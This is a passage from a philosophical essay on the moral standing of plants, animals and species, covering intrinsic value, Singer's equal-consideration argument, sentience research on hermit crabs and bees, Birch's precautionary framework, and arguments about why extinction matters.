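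McShane's main example is love. If a man says he loves his wife but that she matters to him only because she reminds him of someone else, she will doubt that he loves her. Respect and awe also involve treating a thing as important in itself. People can direct these attitudes at the wrong things. Ebenezer Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, valued money for its own sake and people for their usefulness, and McShane says he had it backwards. If nothing had intrinsic value in her sense, love would always rest on a mistake.

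The benefits of having an attitude towards something don't show that it deserves that attitude. McShane imagines an employer who promotes the people who admire her, dismisses the others, and can always tell when admiration is fake. Her staff have a good reason to admire her, but that doesn't make her admirable. McShane makes the same objection to conservationists who say that people should value nature for its own sake because doing so is good for them. That is like offering someone five dollars to be in awe of a mountain, which gives him a reason to feel awe but doesn't show that the mountain deserves it.

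McShane's account is also more modest than Rolston's in some ways. Things can deserve different kinds of care. It makes sense to seal the *Mona Lisa* in a case to stop it changing, but it would be terrible to do that to a daughter. Other considerations can also outweigh intrinsic value. A person hanging by a thread high above a river rightly cares more about the thread than about her stamp collection, even if she values the stamps for themselves and the thread only as a means. McShane leaves open whether anything would have value in a world without valuers. One could say that nothing can deserve a response from beings who don't exist, or that a thing would deserve one if such beings came along.

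This account gives conservationists more to say to an indifferent person than the theory of conferred value does. If a developer doesn't care about the beggar's-tick, Callicott can tell him that other people value the plant for its own sake, whereas McShane can say that he is failing to appreciate something that deserves appreciation. She can say the same of the last man without deciding whether the plants would have any value after his death.

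McShane can't yet prove that plants deserve respect, because she doesn't say what makes a thing deserve respect. She grants that a complete theory would have to name the features that make each attitude appropriate, but she does not attempt this for plants. Svoboda could imagine two worlds that are alike except that the beggar's-tick deserves respect in only one of them, and McShane would have to rely on considered intuition to say which one is ours. Someone defending the claim that children deserve love would have to do the same, although far more people share that intuition.

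McShane's claim that the plant deserves respect also doesn't establish that the developer must not dredge its mudflat. A visitor who is bored by the *Mona Lisa* may be missing something, but he doesn't wrong anybody. To rule out dredging, McShane would need a further argument about how much respect for the plant should count against the reasons for dredging.

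## Does the capacity to feel give animals a moral claim?

A developer who feels nothing for a plant may ask why he should, but nobody has to persuade him that his own toothache is bad. Peter Singer's case for animals starts from this kind of badness:

1. Suffering is bad for the one who suffers.
2. Like interests deserve like weight, whoever has them.
3. Some animals suffer.
4. So the suffering of those animals deserves the same weight as like suffering in human beings.

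In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet explains that two interests are equal when satisfying them would add equally to the well-being of those who have them. In his example, a man named Hugh benefits as much from listening to Chopin as a pig named Pete does from wallowing in mud. A speciesist gives Hugh's interest more weight because Hugh is human.

The argument applies to every animal that suffers. Sentientists also hold that nothing else has moral standing. To support this, they need the further claim that only beings that can feel have interests, which biocentrists deny.

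Evidence can help show whether some animals suffer, but it does not directly show how much their suffering matters morally. Two people could agree that a crab is in agony when a cook drops it into boiling water and still disagree about whether its agony matters as much as a person's.

Singer makes a similar point about human equality. People differ in strength, intelligence and every other capacity, so the statement that all humans are equal can't describe them. He treats it as a rule about how much weight to give their interests, so discoveries about how people differ don't refute it.

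Evidence does help people apply the rule, because it bears on whether two interests are alike. Researchers might find that the same burn hurts a mouse less than a person, or more. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can compare pains across very different species. Lee (2022) replies in *Speciesism and Sentientism* that speciesists need such comparisons too, since they claim to favour human interests over *equal* interests of other animals.

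### Equal weight and unequal lives

Singer's principle is to compare interests, and different beings have different interests, so he doesn't have to value a mouse's life as highly as a child's. Pigs have no interest in voting, for example, so denying them the vote does not wrong them.

Jaquet discusses a case in which a ninety-year-old and a twenty-five-year-old both need a heart transplant, but there is only one heart. Most people think the younger patient has the stronger claim. This is consistent with giving equal interests equal weight, because the younger patient probably has many more years ahead and so has more to gain.

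The child and the mouse, likewise, may have an equal interest in avoiding a burn that would hurt them equally. But if they died, the child would lose perhaps eighty years, with friendships and plans that a mouse could never have, while the mouse would lose a year or two. Singer himself thinks that killing a being with plans for its future is usually worse than killing one without any.

But this reasoning doesn't always put human beings first. A healthy young chimpanzee might lose more by dying than a person with only days to live. Anyone who adds interests together, as Singer does, has to accept that the pain of enough mice could outweigh the pain of one person.

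### How researchers look for feeling

Other animals can't say that they are in pain, as people can, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs. *Evaluating animal consciousness*, by the philosophers Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025, quoted by York University), argues that if humans and other animals behave similarly, and the best explanation of the human behaviour involves conscious experience, that is some evidence of conscious experience in the other animals.

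The main difficulty is that an animal can respond to injury without feeling anything. Most animals have nociceptors, nerve endings that detect damage and can trigger a reflex. A reflex removes the animal from the danger and may have no further effect. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, argues that pain should also change what the animal does later, for instance by making it avoid the place where it was hurt, even if it has to give up something valuable.

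In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues collected such signs into a list of eight, which Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, describe:

| Nervous system | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Weighing harm against reward |
| Brain regions that combine information from several senses | Tending or guarding an injured part of the body |
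| Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Learning to avoid whatever signals harm |
| Responses to harm that change with painkillers or the body's own equivalents | Seeking out painkillers when injured |

The list mostly describes what structures do instead of naming them. Scientists once suspected that only animals with a neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, could feel. They largely abandoned this idea after finding that a different structure does similar work in birds.

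If researchers are highly confident that a group of animals meets at least five of the eight criteria, Birch and colleagues count this as strong evidence of sentience and recommend that welfare laws cover the group. They don't claim that this proves sentience, or even makes it more likely than not.

### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells, which protect them from predators, and they hardly ever leave one without another to move into. Elwood and Mirjam Appel used this reluctance to test whether crabs respond to electric shocks only by reflex.

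Researchers put some hermit crabs in the shells of a periwinkle species that the crabs prefer, and others in the shells of a less popular species. They then shocked the crabs' abdomens every two seconds, making each shock stronger than the last. Crabs in the less popular shells left at an average of 14.99 volts, while those in the preferred shells stayed until 17.7 volts.

*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare of Crustaceans* reports that the type of shell made no difference to the voltage at which the crabs first flinched, so it is unlikely that one kind of shell simply conducted the shock better. The finding also suggests that the flinch was a reflex and that leaving the shell was something more, since the quality of the shell affected only the leaving.

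Another experiment, reported in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?* (Elwood and Appel, 2009), used ten weaker shocks, all at 8 volts. Most crabs stayed in their shells. Only crabs that had received shocks came out, more often from the less popular shells. Some then attacked the shell they had left, as crabs do when they fight over one.

The researchers offered a new shell to the crabs that had stayed in their shells. Crabs that had been shocked approached it sooner, inspected it less and were more likely to move in than those that had not. In another study, Appel and Elwood found similar changes a day after the shocks.

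Crabs were also less likely to leave their shells when the water smelled of a predator. Under increasing shocks, 41% left, compared with 80% when the water smelled of a harmless animal and 95% when the researchers added no smell. However, the crabs that did leave did so at about the same voltage in all three groups.

These results are hard to explain as reflexes because the crabs took into account the quality of the shell and the danger outside. Elwood thinks the results are consistent with pain but don't prove it.

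### Bumblebees at hot feeders

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bumblebees would put up with heat for better food. They let 41 bees one at a time into an arena with four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two, marked with a different colour, held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. After each bee had made several trips with all the feeders at room temperature, the researchers heated the two feeders that always held 40% to 55 °C.

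When all four feeders were equally sweet, the bees had no reason to put up with the heat, and heating two of them cut that pair's share of the feeding from 50% to 30%. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more the bees fed from the hot ones. The bees also preferred the sweeter feeders when nothing was hot, so the important question is whether heat made them more sensitive to how good the alternative was. It did, but the statistical evidence is modest. If heat made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in 25.

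The average number of times the bees landed on a feeder without drinking fell from 2.45 on the first trip to 1.09 on the last, which suggests that they had learned what the colours meant and no longer had to test each feeder. Their choices therefore depended on memory, which involves processing in the brain and not only in the nerves near the skin. Gibbons and colleagues say that this is consistent with bees feeling pain but isn't a formal proof.

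### Can an animal weigh harms without feeling them?

One way to test the criteria is to apply them to things that nearly everyone thinks feel nothing. Fischer and colleagues discuss several, including plants, severed spinal cords, unconscious people, and animals whose higher brain has been surgically removed or disconnected. Unconscious people meet all four criteria about the nervous system. Rats without a working higher brain still protect their injuries, and cats in the same state can learn some simple associations.

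The unconscious people are not a serious counterexample. The criteria are supposed to show what a kind of animal can feel, and these people have the equipment for feeling even though it isn't working at the moment. The rats and cats are a bigger problem, because they show some of the behaviour on the list, presumably without feeling anything.

In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Humphrey (2025) goes much further and argues that only mammals and birds feel anything. He bases this partly on a monkey named Helen, whose visual cortex his supervisor, Larry Weiskrantz, had removed. Helen seemed completely blind, but Humphrey coaxed her into using the older visual pathway that mammals share with frogs. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts.

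Weiskrantz then tested a man who had lost part of his visual cortex. He insisted that he saw nothing on his right side, but he could correctly guess the position and shape of objects there. Weiskrantz called this "blindsight". Humphrey thinks that frogs see in the same way, and that they probably have no conscious experience of sight or pain. He classes bees and octopuses as clever animals that don't feel.

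On his account, feeling depends on self-sustaining loops of brain activity. Warm blood made such loops more likely by nearly tripling the speed of nerve signals. He also thinks that feeling gives an animal a sense of self, which is most useful to animals with independent and social lives. He therefore looks for signs such as seeking sensations for their own sake and understanding the feelings of others, and finds them in dogs and parrots but not in lobsters or frogs.

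This theory is coherent, but the evidence for it is thin, and Humphrey admits that his account of how sensation evolved can be only partly right. Blindsight shows that sight can guide behaviour without visual sensation, but it doesn't show that animals can weigh injuries against food without feeling pain. His signs also seem better suited to detecting a sense of self than to detecting pain, since a creature could be in severe pain without any sense of self. He also doubts the consensus among philosophers that newborn babies feel pain, which will make many readers doubt his signs instead.

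But Humphrey is right that if feeling evolved by natural selection, it must have made some difference to what animals do. Feeling could therefore leave evidence, whereas Svoboda's investigator, Hubert, couldn't find evidence of mind-independent value because it made no difference to anything he observed. The dispute is about which behaviour would be less likely without feeling. Browning and Birch, in *Animal sentience*, suggest borrowing methods from research on people, where scientists can already partly separate conscious from unconscious perception, and developing similar methods for feelings such as pain.

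### Where scientific opinion stands

The best-known statement of scientific opinion is New York University's *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024). Its signatories find "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. They add that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect the animal. According to Scientific American's *The Secret to Understanding Animal Consciousness May Be Joy*, more than 500 scientists and researchers have signed. But The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* reports that scientists at the launch argued about whether to issue such a statement at all.

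The signatories' last claim is a moral one, so the evidence for the other two doesn't establish it.

Two recent reviews use Birch's eight criteria for sentience. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026) finds that octopuses and cuttlefish meet six, squid five and nautiluses only one. Nautiluses scored low because there has been little research on them. Whenever a group did not meet a criterion, the reason was a lack of evidence, not evidence that the animals lacked the feature. A low score therefore gives us little reason to believe that an animal doesn't feel.

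Fischer and colleagues report that adult cockroaches, termites, flies and mosquitoes meet six of the criteria. To show that a threshold of five is high enough, they cite the United States' decision in 1970 to extend its Animal Welfare Act to birds, except those in laboratories and on farms. On the evidence then available, birds met only three criteria with high confidence. The researchers argue that people who approve of that decision can't call the evidence about insects too weak.

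One could object that legislators in 1970 had good reason to think that birds feel, apart from any published research. Fischer and colleagues reply that many people then regarded birds as little more than automata. Even so, people now approve of the decision probably in part because it turned out to be right, and nobody yet knows whether the same will be true of insects.

Even Humphrey accepts that mammals and birds feel. If he is right, Singer's factual premise is still true of the mouse, and of the pigs and chickens that people eat. The disagreement is about fish, octopuses, crabs and insects, which are far more numerous.

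### Acting before the question is settled

A driver who sees a shape in the road that could be a child or a rubbish bag should brake before finding out which it is. Birch's proposal for uncertain cases rests on a similar thought. He starts from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through recklessness. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) proposes replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with the question of whether a creature is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither. A candidate is, roughly, a creature for which the evidence makes feeling a realistic possibility. People who make decisions about candidates ought to consider which precautions would be proportionate to the risk.

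This changes Singer's factual premise to the claim that some animals *may* suffer, which is much easier to establish, and his moral premise to one about reckless risk. The British government has already acted on similar reasoning. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* explains that a 2022 law recognises octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient, following a review of more than 300 studies, although scientists still disagree about the evidence.

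Classing an animal as a candidate for sentience doesn't determine how people should treat it. Stunning a crab before boiling it is a small burden compared with the minutes of agony it might prevent. Mosquitoes meet as many of the criteria as octopuses, but they carry malaria, so leaving them alone isn't proportionate. A proportionate response might be to choose a control method that kills them quickly, if one works as well as the alternatives.

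Critics doubt that the proposal is as neutral as Birch intends. Lakhany (2026), in *Walking the Tightrope*, notes that Birch counts biopsychism, the view that all living organisms are conscious, as a position that reasonable people can hold. If that were enough to make an organism a candidate, every living thing would be one, and the category would be useless as a guide. Birch avoids this by requiring scientific evidence, but biopsychists think such evidence is irrelevant, so requiring it already takes a side. Lakhany seems right, but any useful rule has to take some side, and a person who requires evidence before restricting what people do can defend that choice openly.

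Żuradzki (2026), in *The varieties of precaution*, asks Birch for a better defence of giving priority to avoiding the mistake of failing to recognise that a creature feels. Wrongly concluding that a creature feels can also cause harm. If fruit flies feel nothing, for example, restricting research on them could delay treatments for people, who certainly do feel.

### Kagan's dilemma

The philosopher Shelly Kagan accepts that animals suffer but objects to Singer's principle. In a 2016 article, he asked what makes two interests alike. Jaquet presents his objection as a dilemma.

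Kagan imagines two prisoners who are equally miserable for equally long. One is innocent, and the other is being justly punished for a horrible crime. Many people think that the innocent prisoner's misery matters more. If they are right, and if interests are equal when they affect well-being equally, then equal interests don't always deserve equal weight. The difference between humans and other animals might be another reason to weigh equal interests differently.

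If interests are instead alike only when they are alike in every morally relevant way, the principle is safe, but a speciesist can accept it and still insist that the sufferer's species is morally relevant. Singer would have to assume that species isn't relevant, which is what he set out to prove.

Singer replied that he means equal effects on well-being. He can still justify punishing the guilty, he said, because punishment deters crimes that would hurt other people. Jaquet thinks that this misses the point, because Kagan claimed that the criminal's suffering matters less, and deterrence doesn't explain why it would. Jaquet adds that many people also give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, and to those of their own children. (He suspects that these intuitions are mistaken, and that evolution explains some of them, but most speciesists take them seriously.)

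Jaquet also objects that speciesists, by definition, reject giving equal weight to equal interests, so Singer can't use that principle as a premise against them. Singer's independent argument for the principle was that it best explains what people mean by human equality. But a principle of equal weight for equal *human* interests explains that just as well.

Jaquet therefore offers a different argument:

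- Equal interests deserve equal weight when those who have them differ only in a merely biological way.
- Being human is a merely biological property.
- So the equal interests of humans and other animals deserve equal weight.

He calls a property merely biological if it is a feature of the body that implies nothing about the mind, such as skin colour. He borrows an example that the philosopher James Rachels took from a science fiction story, in which children on Earth torment a teacher from Mars whose mind is just like a human being's. The children are wrong to torment him because only his body is different.

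Kagan's example of prisoners doesn't undermine this argument, since guilt is not a merely biological property. For the seemingly harder case of parenthood, Jaquet gives the example of someone with one biological child and one adopted child. It would be wrong to favour the first merely because of the biological connection, so what matters is the relationship between parent and child.

Jaquet's argument is better than Singer's because a person can accept its premise about biology before deciding what she thinks about animals. But it proves less than Singer wanted. Most human beings differ from mice in their minds as well as their bodies, so someone who gives a person's pain extra weight because people can reason isn't relying on a merely biological difference. Jaquet's argument doesn't refute her view.

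Kagan holds a view of this kind, modal personism, which gives extra weight to the interests of any being that is rational and self-conscious or *could have been*. Jaquet agrees with critics who find it implausible about human beings who could never have been rational. A simpler view is that a being's ability to reason makes its pain matter more. To answer it, a sentientist has to appeal to cases. For example, a professor's toothache doesn't seem to matter more than a toddler's equally painful one. This judgment is an intuition, though a considered one that many people share.

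### Williams's human prejudice

Bernard Williams defended the preference for human beings without appealing to any special feature they have. In a late essay, *The Human Prejudice*, he denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which human beings are more important than other creatures. He thought it was enough that they are important to one another. People treat "it's a human being" as a reason for helping someone, without further argument. Williams thought racism was different, because racists who try to justify themselves usually have to invent facts about the people they despise.

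Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who arrive on Earth and conclude that it would be better off without us. He thought that a person who gave in to their arguments would be making a mistake, and that we could reasonably ask her whose side she was on.

Singer answers that people ask the same question in racial and religious wars, where it serves to silence anyone who doubts the cause. The example also has a weakness, because Singer's principle already counts the very strong interest human beings have in not being wiped out. Resisting the aliens therefore makes sense even if human and alien interests deserve equal weight. Mice would be just as justified in resisting us if they could.

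A more modest version of Williams's view is that human beings have no higher standing than other animals but owe each other special consideration, as members of a family do. Jaquet calls this indexical speciesism. Singer's principle rules it out, but it also rules out giving extra weight to the interests of one's own children. Jaquet points out that weakening the principle to allow for parents would allow for indexical speciesism too. However, Jaquet's point about adoption makes the view less plausible. If sharing a life matters within families and sharing genes doesn't, the same may be true of species, and some dogs share our lives more closely than most human strangers do.

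Some philosophers, such as Cora Diamond, reply that being human is itself a kind of social membership. Jaquet objects that some human beings live in complete isolation, though Diamond could answer that other people are still ready to treat them as members. Even if she is right, such favouritism has limits, as it does within families.

### Is favouring sentience another prejudice?

Biocentrists object that sentientism is too narrow. They ask why, if it is arbitrary to exclude a mouse because it isn't human, it isn't also arbitrary to exclude a plant such as the beggar's-tick because it can't feel. Kagan makes a similar comparison when he calls Singer a "sentientist".

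Paul Taylor gave biocentrism its fullest defence in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He argued that anyone who accepts four beliefs, which he thought made up an informed view of the living world, will find it fitting to respect every organism. These are that humans belong to the community of life on the same terms as other species, that all species depend on one another, that every organism is a "teleological center of life" whose activities are organised towards its own survival and reproduction, and that humans are not naturally superior to other living things. Humans reason better than cheetahs, but cheetahs run faster, and Taylor thought that people rank reasoning above speed only because reasoning is central to human life. One could also argue that people rank feeling above growth only because feeling is central to human life.

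Lee answers that a speciesist admits that a pig has an interest in avoiding pain but gives it less weight, whereas a sentientist thinks that a plant such as the beggar's-tick has no interests at all. Lee therefore defines sentientism as the view that consciousness is what makes something capable of having interests. On this definition, a sentientist can consistently hold that equal interests matter equally.

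Lee recognises that a speciesist could make the same move and say that only human beings have interests. But the speciesist would then have to deny that anyone can harm a dog, which almost nobody believes. By contrast, it is far from obvious that an organism without consciousness can be better or worse off in the sense that matters. On most theories of well-being, what is good for someone is pleasure, getting what one wants, or things such as knowledge and friendship, and some philosophers argue that each of these requires consciousness.

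Lee claims only that this puts a heavier burden of proof on the biocentrist, and not that plants have no interests. Even this depends partly on whom one asks, because Lee's evidence is largely the opinion of contemporary philosophers. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* mentions the Jain principle of non-violence towards all living beings, which doesn't depend on whether they can suffer. (The example isn't perfect, since Jains traditionally believe that plants have a sense of touch.)

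The dispute therefore depends on whether things can be good for a plant in a way that matters morally. Dredging spoil is bad for the beggar's-tick, but rust is bad for a car, and Singer points out that neither plants nor cars are conscious. Taylor would answer that what is good for a car depends on what people want it for, whereas a plant has goals of its own. That is a real difference, but a plant may have a goal in this sense without benefiting from reaching it. The beggar's-tick puts its resources into making seeds, then dies within the year. A biologist can explain how this helps the plant's line continue, but it is much harder to say whether it is good for the plant itself, because the plant doesn't want or enjoy anything.

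The charge that sentientists favour beings like us is weaker than it looks. They ask people to care about octopuses and possibly cockroaches, which few people find appealing, and they give no direct weight to oak trees, which volunteers in Miralles and colleagues' study were unusually willing to save. Humans do have the capacity to feel, but sentientists can explain that it matters because a being that feels can mind what happens to it.

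Taylor's view also has a problem, because he thought that all organisms have the same inherent worth. Taken alone, this would make weeding a garden comparable to a massacre. He added rules for conflicts, which allow people to eat and to defend themselves against dangerous organisms. People may also pursue some less basic aims, such as building a library, if they do as little harm as possible and make up for it elsewhere. Critics suspect that these exceptions undo much of the equality.

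Attfield avoids the problem by giving every living thing moral standing but allowing some to matter far more than others. On his view, a single weed's moral claim might be so slight that almost any human need would outweigh it. Experiments like those on crabs and bees can't refute this, since he doesn't say the weed feels anything. A claim that small would still count against the last man, who gains almost nothing by destroying the plants, but it would rarely outweigh a developer's decent reason to dredge.

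## Does a species matter beyond its individual members?

Suppose fire is spreading across two small islands. One island has a hundred house mice, and the other has the last hundred mice of a rare species. The mice are equally healthy and would suffer equally, and a rescuer has time to reach only one island. Most people would probably want her to save the rare mice. But a sentientist has no reason to prefer either island, and neither does a biocentrist who agrees with Taylor that all organisms have the same worth.

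Both could look for some difference between the individual mice. The philosopher Nicholas Agar points out that an animal's goals include mating and leaving descendants, which it can't do without others of its kind. The death of one house mouse makes almost no difference to other house mice, but when one of the last hundred rare mice dies, the other ninety-nine have fewer possible mates. This is a good reason to give a single rare mouse priority, but it works less well on the island, where all hundred would die together and no survivors would lack mates. People may also owe the rare mice something if they made them rare by taking their habitat. But most of us would presumably make the same choice if the species had always lived on one small island.

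Gunn (1980), in *Why Should We Care about Rare Species?*, concluded that neither animal rights nor concern for human beings satisfactorily explains why exterminating a species is wrong. He thought the explanation had to be that each species has intrinsic value. Whether that is plausible depends partly on what a species is.

### What is a species?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists offer more than twenty definitions of "species". Rolston sorts the main ones into four groups. Organisms may belong to the same species because they have the same anatomy, can interbreed, share a line of descent, or have a common genome. These criteria usually give the same answer, but not always. Botanists disagree about whether a rare mallow in Illinois and another in Virginia are one species or two. Ornithologists merged the Baltimore oriole and Bullock's oriole into one species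 in the 1970s and separated them again in the 1990s, though the birds themselves had not changed.

Philosophers disagree about what a species is. It could be a class, like the class of triangles, whose members belong to it because they share some feature. Nobody can damage the class of triangles, and if a species is also a class, killing all its members only leaves it empty. Someone could in principle refill it by making similar organisms in a laboratory.

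Many philosophers of biology, following Michael Ghiselin and David Hull, think a species is a lineage. On this view it is a particular thing with a place, a beginning and an end, and organisms are parts of it, much as cells are parts of a body. Similar organisms that evolved on another planet would not belong to it, and a species that has ended can't begin again.

A species could also be a group of related organisms that share a form of life, meaning a way of feeding, moving, reproducing and so on. Ronald Sandler, who has written widely on the ethics of species, prefers this account. It does not require a species to be anything beyond its organisms.

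Rolston accepts that it would be odd to have duties to species if they were only convenient labels for taxonomists. He thinks they are more like mountains, which existed before anyone mapped them, even though it is often unclear where one ends and the next begins. The comparison is a good one, but it does little to show that we have duties to species, since few people think they have duties to a mountain merely because it is real.

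### Superkilling

Rolston thinks of a species as a lineage that carries a form of life through time, with each organism representing it for a while. One of his examples is Chapman's rhododendron, an endangered shrub of the south-eastern United States, which could not adapt to a changing environment if new shrubs didn't replace old ones. When the last shrub dies, a process that has lasted many thousands of years ends. Rolston calls this "a kind of superkilling" because it destroys the form as well as the individuals. He thinks the form matters more than any individual that has it, so he considers the species a more appropriate object of moral concern than the organism.

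He doesn't think the duty is absolute. It can give way when the species is a pest or causes disease, and it covers only extinctions that people bring about.

A variation on the island case helps show what he means. Suppose that nobody kills the last hundred rare mice, but a chemical in the water makes them infertile without hurting them. They live long, contented lives, and then the species dies out. Anyone who thinks this is a great loss is concerned about something other than the deaths of individual mice. The conservation biologists Michael Soulé and Bruce Wilcox drew the same distinction, between death and an end to birth.

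The word "superkilling" suggests more than this, however. Killing a person or a mouse is wrong largely because of what the victim loses. Rolston writes that a species "defends" its form of life by reproducing, but individual rhododendrons make the seeds. He also seems undecided about whether a species can be a victim, writing in one place that a species as such can't be directly helped or hurt and in another that endangered species have a welfare of their own.

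The finality of extinction doesn't settle the matter either, because some things are better gone for good. People celebrated the eradication of smallpox because it was final. Rolston answers that the forms of life on Earth are "on the whole, good kinds", which may well be true. But then whether superkilling is bad depends on whether what dies out is good, and he takes that goodness to be mind-independent.

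### Does a species have interests?

Feinberg held that only things with interests can have rights, and concluded that species have no rights. He still thought that people have a duty to future human beings to protect endangered species. In *Why Preserve Species?* (1980), Robert Elliot asked whether preserving a species has any value beyond its effects on the species' members. If a species has no interests, it is hard to see how its loss could wrong the species itself.

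Lawrence Johnson accepts that interests are what matter but thinks that species have them. Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, reconstruct his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A species is a particular thing with a location in space and time.
2. It is also a living thing, that is, a process that takes in energy and keeps itself in working order.
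3. A living thing has an interest in whatever helps it to function as the particular process it is.
4. So a species has interests, and these are more than the sum of its members' interests.

Sandler and Crane accept the first step but doubt the second. The parts of an organism depend closely on one another, whereas wolves in Canada can manage well without wolves in Spain. An organism also keeps the same genes all its life, which limits what it can become, but a species can change without any fixed limit. Johnson can define "living" loosely enough to include species, but then it is doubtful that everything that counts as living has interests.

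Sandler and Crane also ask Johnson to say what a species has an interest in. It can't simply be staying the same, because a species that never changes may die out when its environment changes. They think the best answer is that a species does well when it has a large population, lasts a long time and adapts easily. But these are strange interests to care about. An individual wolf does well by running with a pack and avoiding injury, and the species does neither. If population size is what counts, few birds have done better than the chicken, which people breed by the billion, mostly on factory farms. Given the conditions on those farms, it would be hard to argue that things are going well for chickens in any sense that matters.

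Even if a species has interests, it doesn't follow that people should care about them. Johnson points out that human beings have interests they are not conscious of, and that these count. Sandler and Crane reply that these interests count because they belong to someone who already matters. Johnson also speculates that a person of good character would care about the future of humanity as a whole. But his argument applies equally to any species, so if it works, it gives *E. coli* the same standing as *Homo sapiens*.

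Johnson's position is harder for biocentrists to dismiss, because their own argument may commit them to something like it. Some of them, including Agar and Gary Varner, derive the interests of plants from natural selection. They argue that hearts are for pumping blood because animals have hearts today as a result of past hearts pumping blood. A plant's parts have purposes in the same way, and the plant has an interest in fulfilling them. But philosophers of biology now distinguish several things that natural selection could be said to act on. Genes make copies of themselves, organisms cope with the environment or fail to, and lineages build up the adaptations that result. If interests belong to whatever acquires the adaptations, they belong to the lineage.

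A biocentrist could reply that interests belong to whatever copes with the environment, which is usually an organism. That seems reasonable, but she would need to justify it on grounds other than that it gives the result she wants. Sentientists don't face this problem because they doubt that plants have interests.

### Flourishing and design

In a 2016 book, Ian Smith argued that a species flourishes when its organisms keep producing fertile offspring and it remains safe from extinction, and that this flourishing gives people a reason to preserve it. His main example is the humpback chub, a fish of the Colorado River. A review of his book, *Endangered Species and Intrinsic Value*, describes the chub as quite ugly and of no appreciable instrumental value.

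Smith avoids having to show that a species is like an animal. But if flourishing partly consists in not being extinct, extinction is obviously bad for a species, and a sceptic can still ask why that flourishing should matter to anyone else. The same question came up about the good of HIV. Smith's conception of a species also raises a problem. He draws on the biologist Willi Hennig, for whom a species begins when a lineage splits and ends when it splits again or dies out. If the chub divided into two thriving species, the original would therefore no longer exist. Hardly anyone would mourn it, which suggests that people care more about the line of life continuing than about the species as Hennig defines it.

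Brendan Cline argues that the value lies in the design that organisms embody. Evolution has produced unique and irreplaceable structures and strategies, and people recognise their value when they feel wonder at them. This gives a neat answer to the island puzzle, because the last hundred rare mice are the only remaining examples of their design, while millions of other house mice share the design of the hundred on the other island.

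Cline's account also implies that some extinctions are much worse than others. Losing the last elephants would destroy designs that exist nowhere else. Losing the beggar's-tick would be less bad because it differs less from its relatives, although its seeds are suited to the tidal zone. This ranking seems sensible, but the malaria parasite is also ingeniously designed, so Cline needs to allow other considerations to outweigh design. A design could also survive in a few captive animals or a freezer full of seeds. That would not satisfy Rolston, who thinks a species should go on evolving in the habitat that shaped it and that zoos only "lock up a collection of individuals".

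### Species that people care about

Sandler rejects the idea that species have value regardless of what anyone thinks of them. In a 2012 book he argues that they can still be valuable for their own sake, because people value them that way. He distinguishes two forms of this value. A species has preference value if people simply have a preference for it, and integral value if valuing it follows from a person's worldview or deepest commitments.

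Someone who likes the idea of pandas living in the wild gives them preference value. Someone who believes that God told Noah to keep every kind of creature alive has a different sort of reason to care about species. Rolston calls the ark the first endangered species project. The panda lover could lose interest without changing much else in her life, but the believer would have to give up part of her religion. People also tend to think they should take a neighbour's deepest commitments more seriously than her tastes.

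This account requires much less than Rolston's or Johnson's, but it protects only species that somebody values. That seems to leave out most insects, which nobody has described. But a commitment can be general. The believer cares about every kind of creature, including those nobody has found yet, just as expectant parents can care about a child they haven't met. If enough people have commitments like hers, integral value could cover the beggar's-tick and the undescribed beetles too.

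About four in five Americans tell researchers that wildlife has intrinsic value, so commitments of this kind may be common, though the surveys reveal little about their strength. The account also shares the weakness Gunn saw in human-centred ethics, because it protects species only while enough people care about them. And it implies that a developer who wipes out the beggar's-tick wrongs the people who value it, but not the plant or its species. Sandler thinks we can't defend any stronger claim, and the problems with Rolston's and Johnson's arguments give him some support.

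### Tigers, orioles and ugly fish

People often compare the loss of a species to the loss of a great work of art. Lilly-Marlene Russow accepted the comparison in 1981 but argued that people admire the beauty of individual tigers, not of the species *Panthera tigris*. In her view, rare animals matter more only because people have fewer chances to see them.

Russow reached this view by testing other explanations on particular cases, which are listed in teaching slides from Manchester University. Père David's deer, which died out in the wild but survived in captivity, suggests that a species can be worth saving even when it has no ecological role. The orioles suggest that the number of species isn't what matters, and the zebra suggests that having a distinctive feature may matter.

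In *Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Jay Odenbaugh and Levi Tenen give a counterexample to Russow's explanation of why rarity matters. Wolverines are elusive but not endangered. Suppose a hiker is as likely to see a wolverine as to see some endangered animal. The endangered animal still seems to have a special value that the wolverine lacks, so the chance of seeing it can't be the whole explanation.

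Odenbaugh and Tenen think that a species itself can be beautiful, as a piece of music can be beautiful in a way that its separate notes are not. People find the moon beautiful without seeing its whole surface at once, so the fact that nobody can see a whole species doesn't rule out finding it beautiful. They suggest that we appreciate a species by watching animals court, feed and raise their young, and thinking of these activities as part of the species' life. Seeing one of the last members of a species can be like hearing the last notes of a performance, because each member plays a larger part when fewer remain.

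They are probably right that people can have this experience, but it is less clear that the experience gives a reason for conservation. If it becomes more moving as the species dwindles, it should be most moving when one animal is left, and nobody would want to bring that about.

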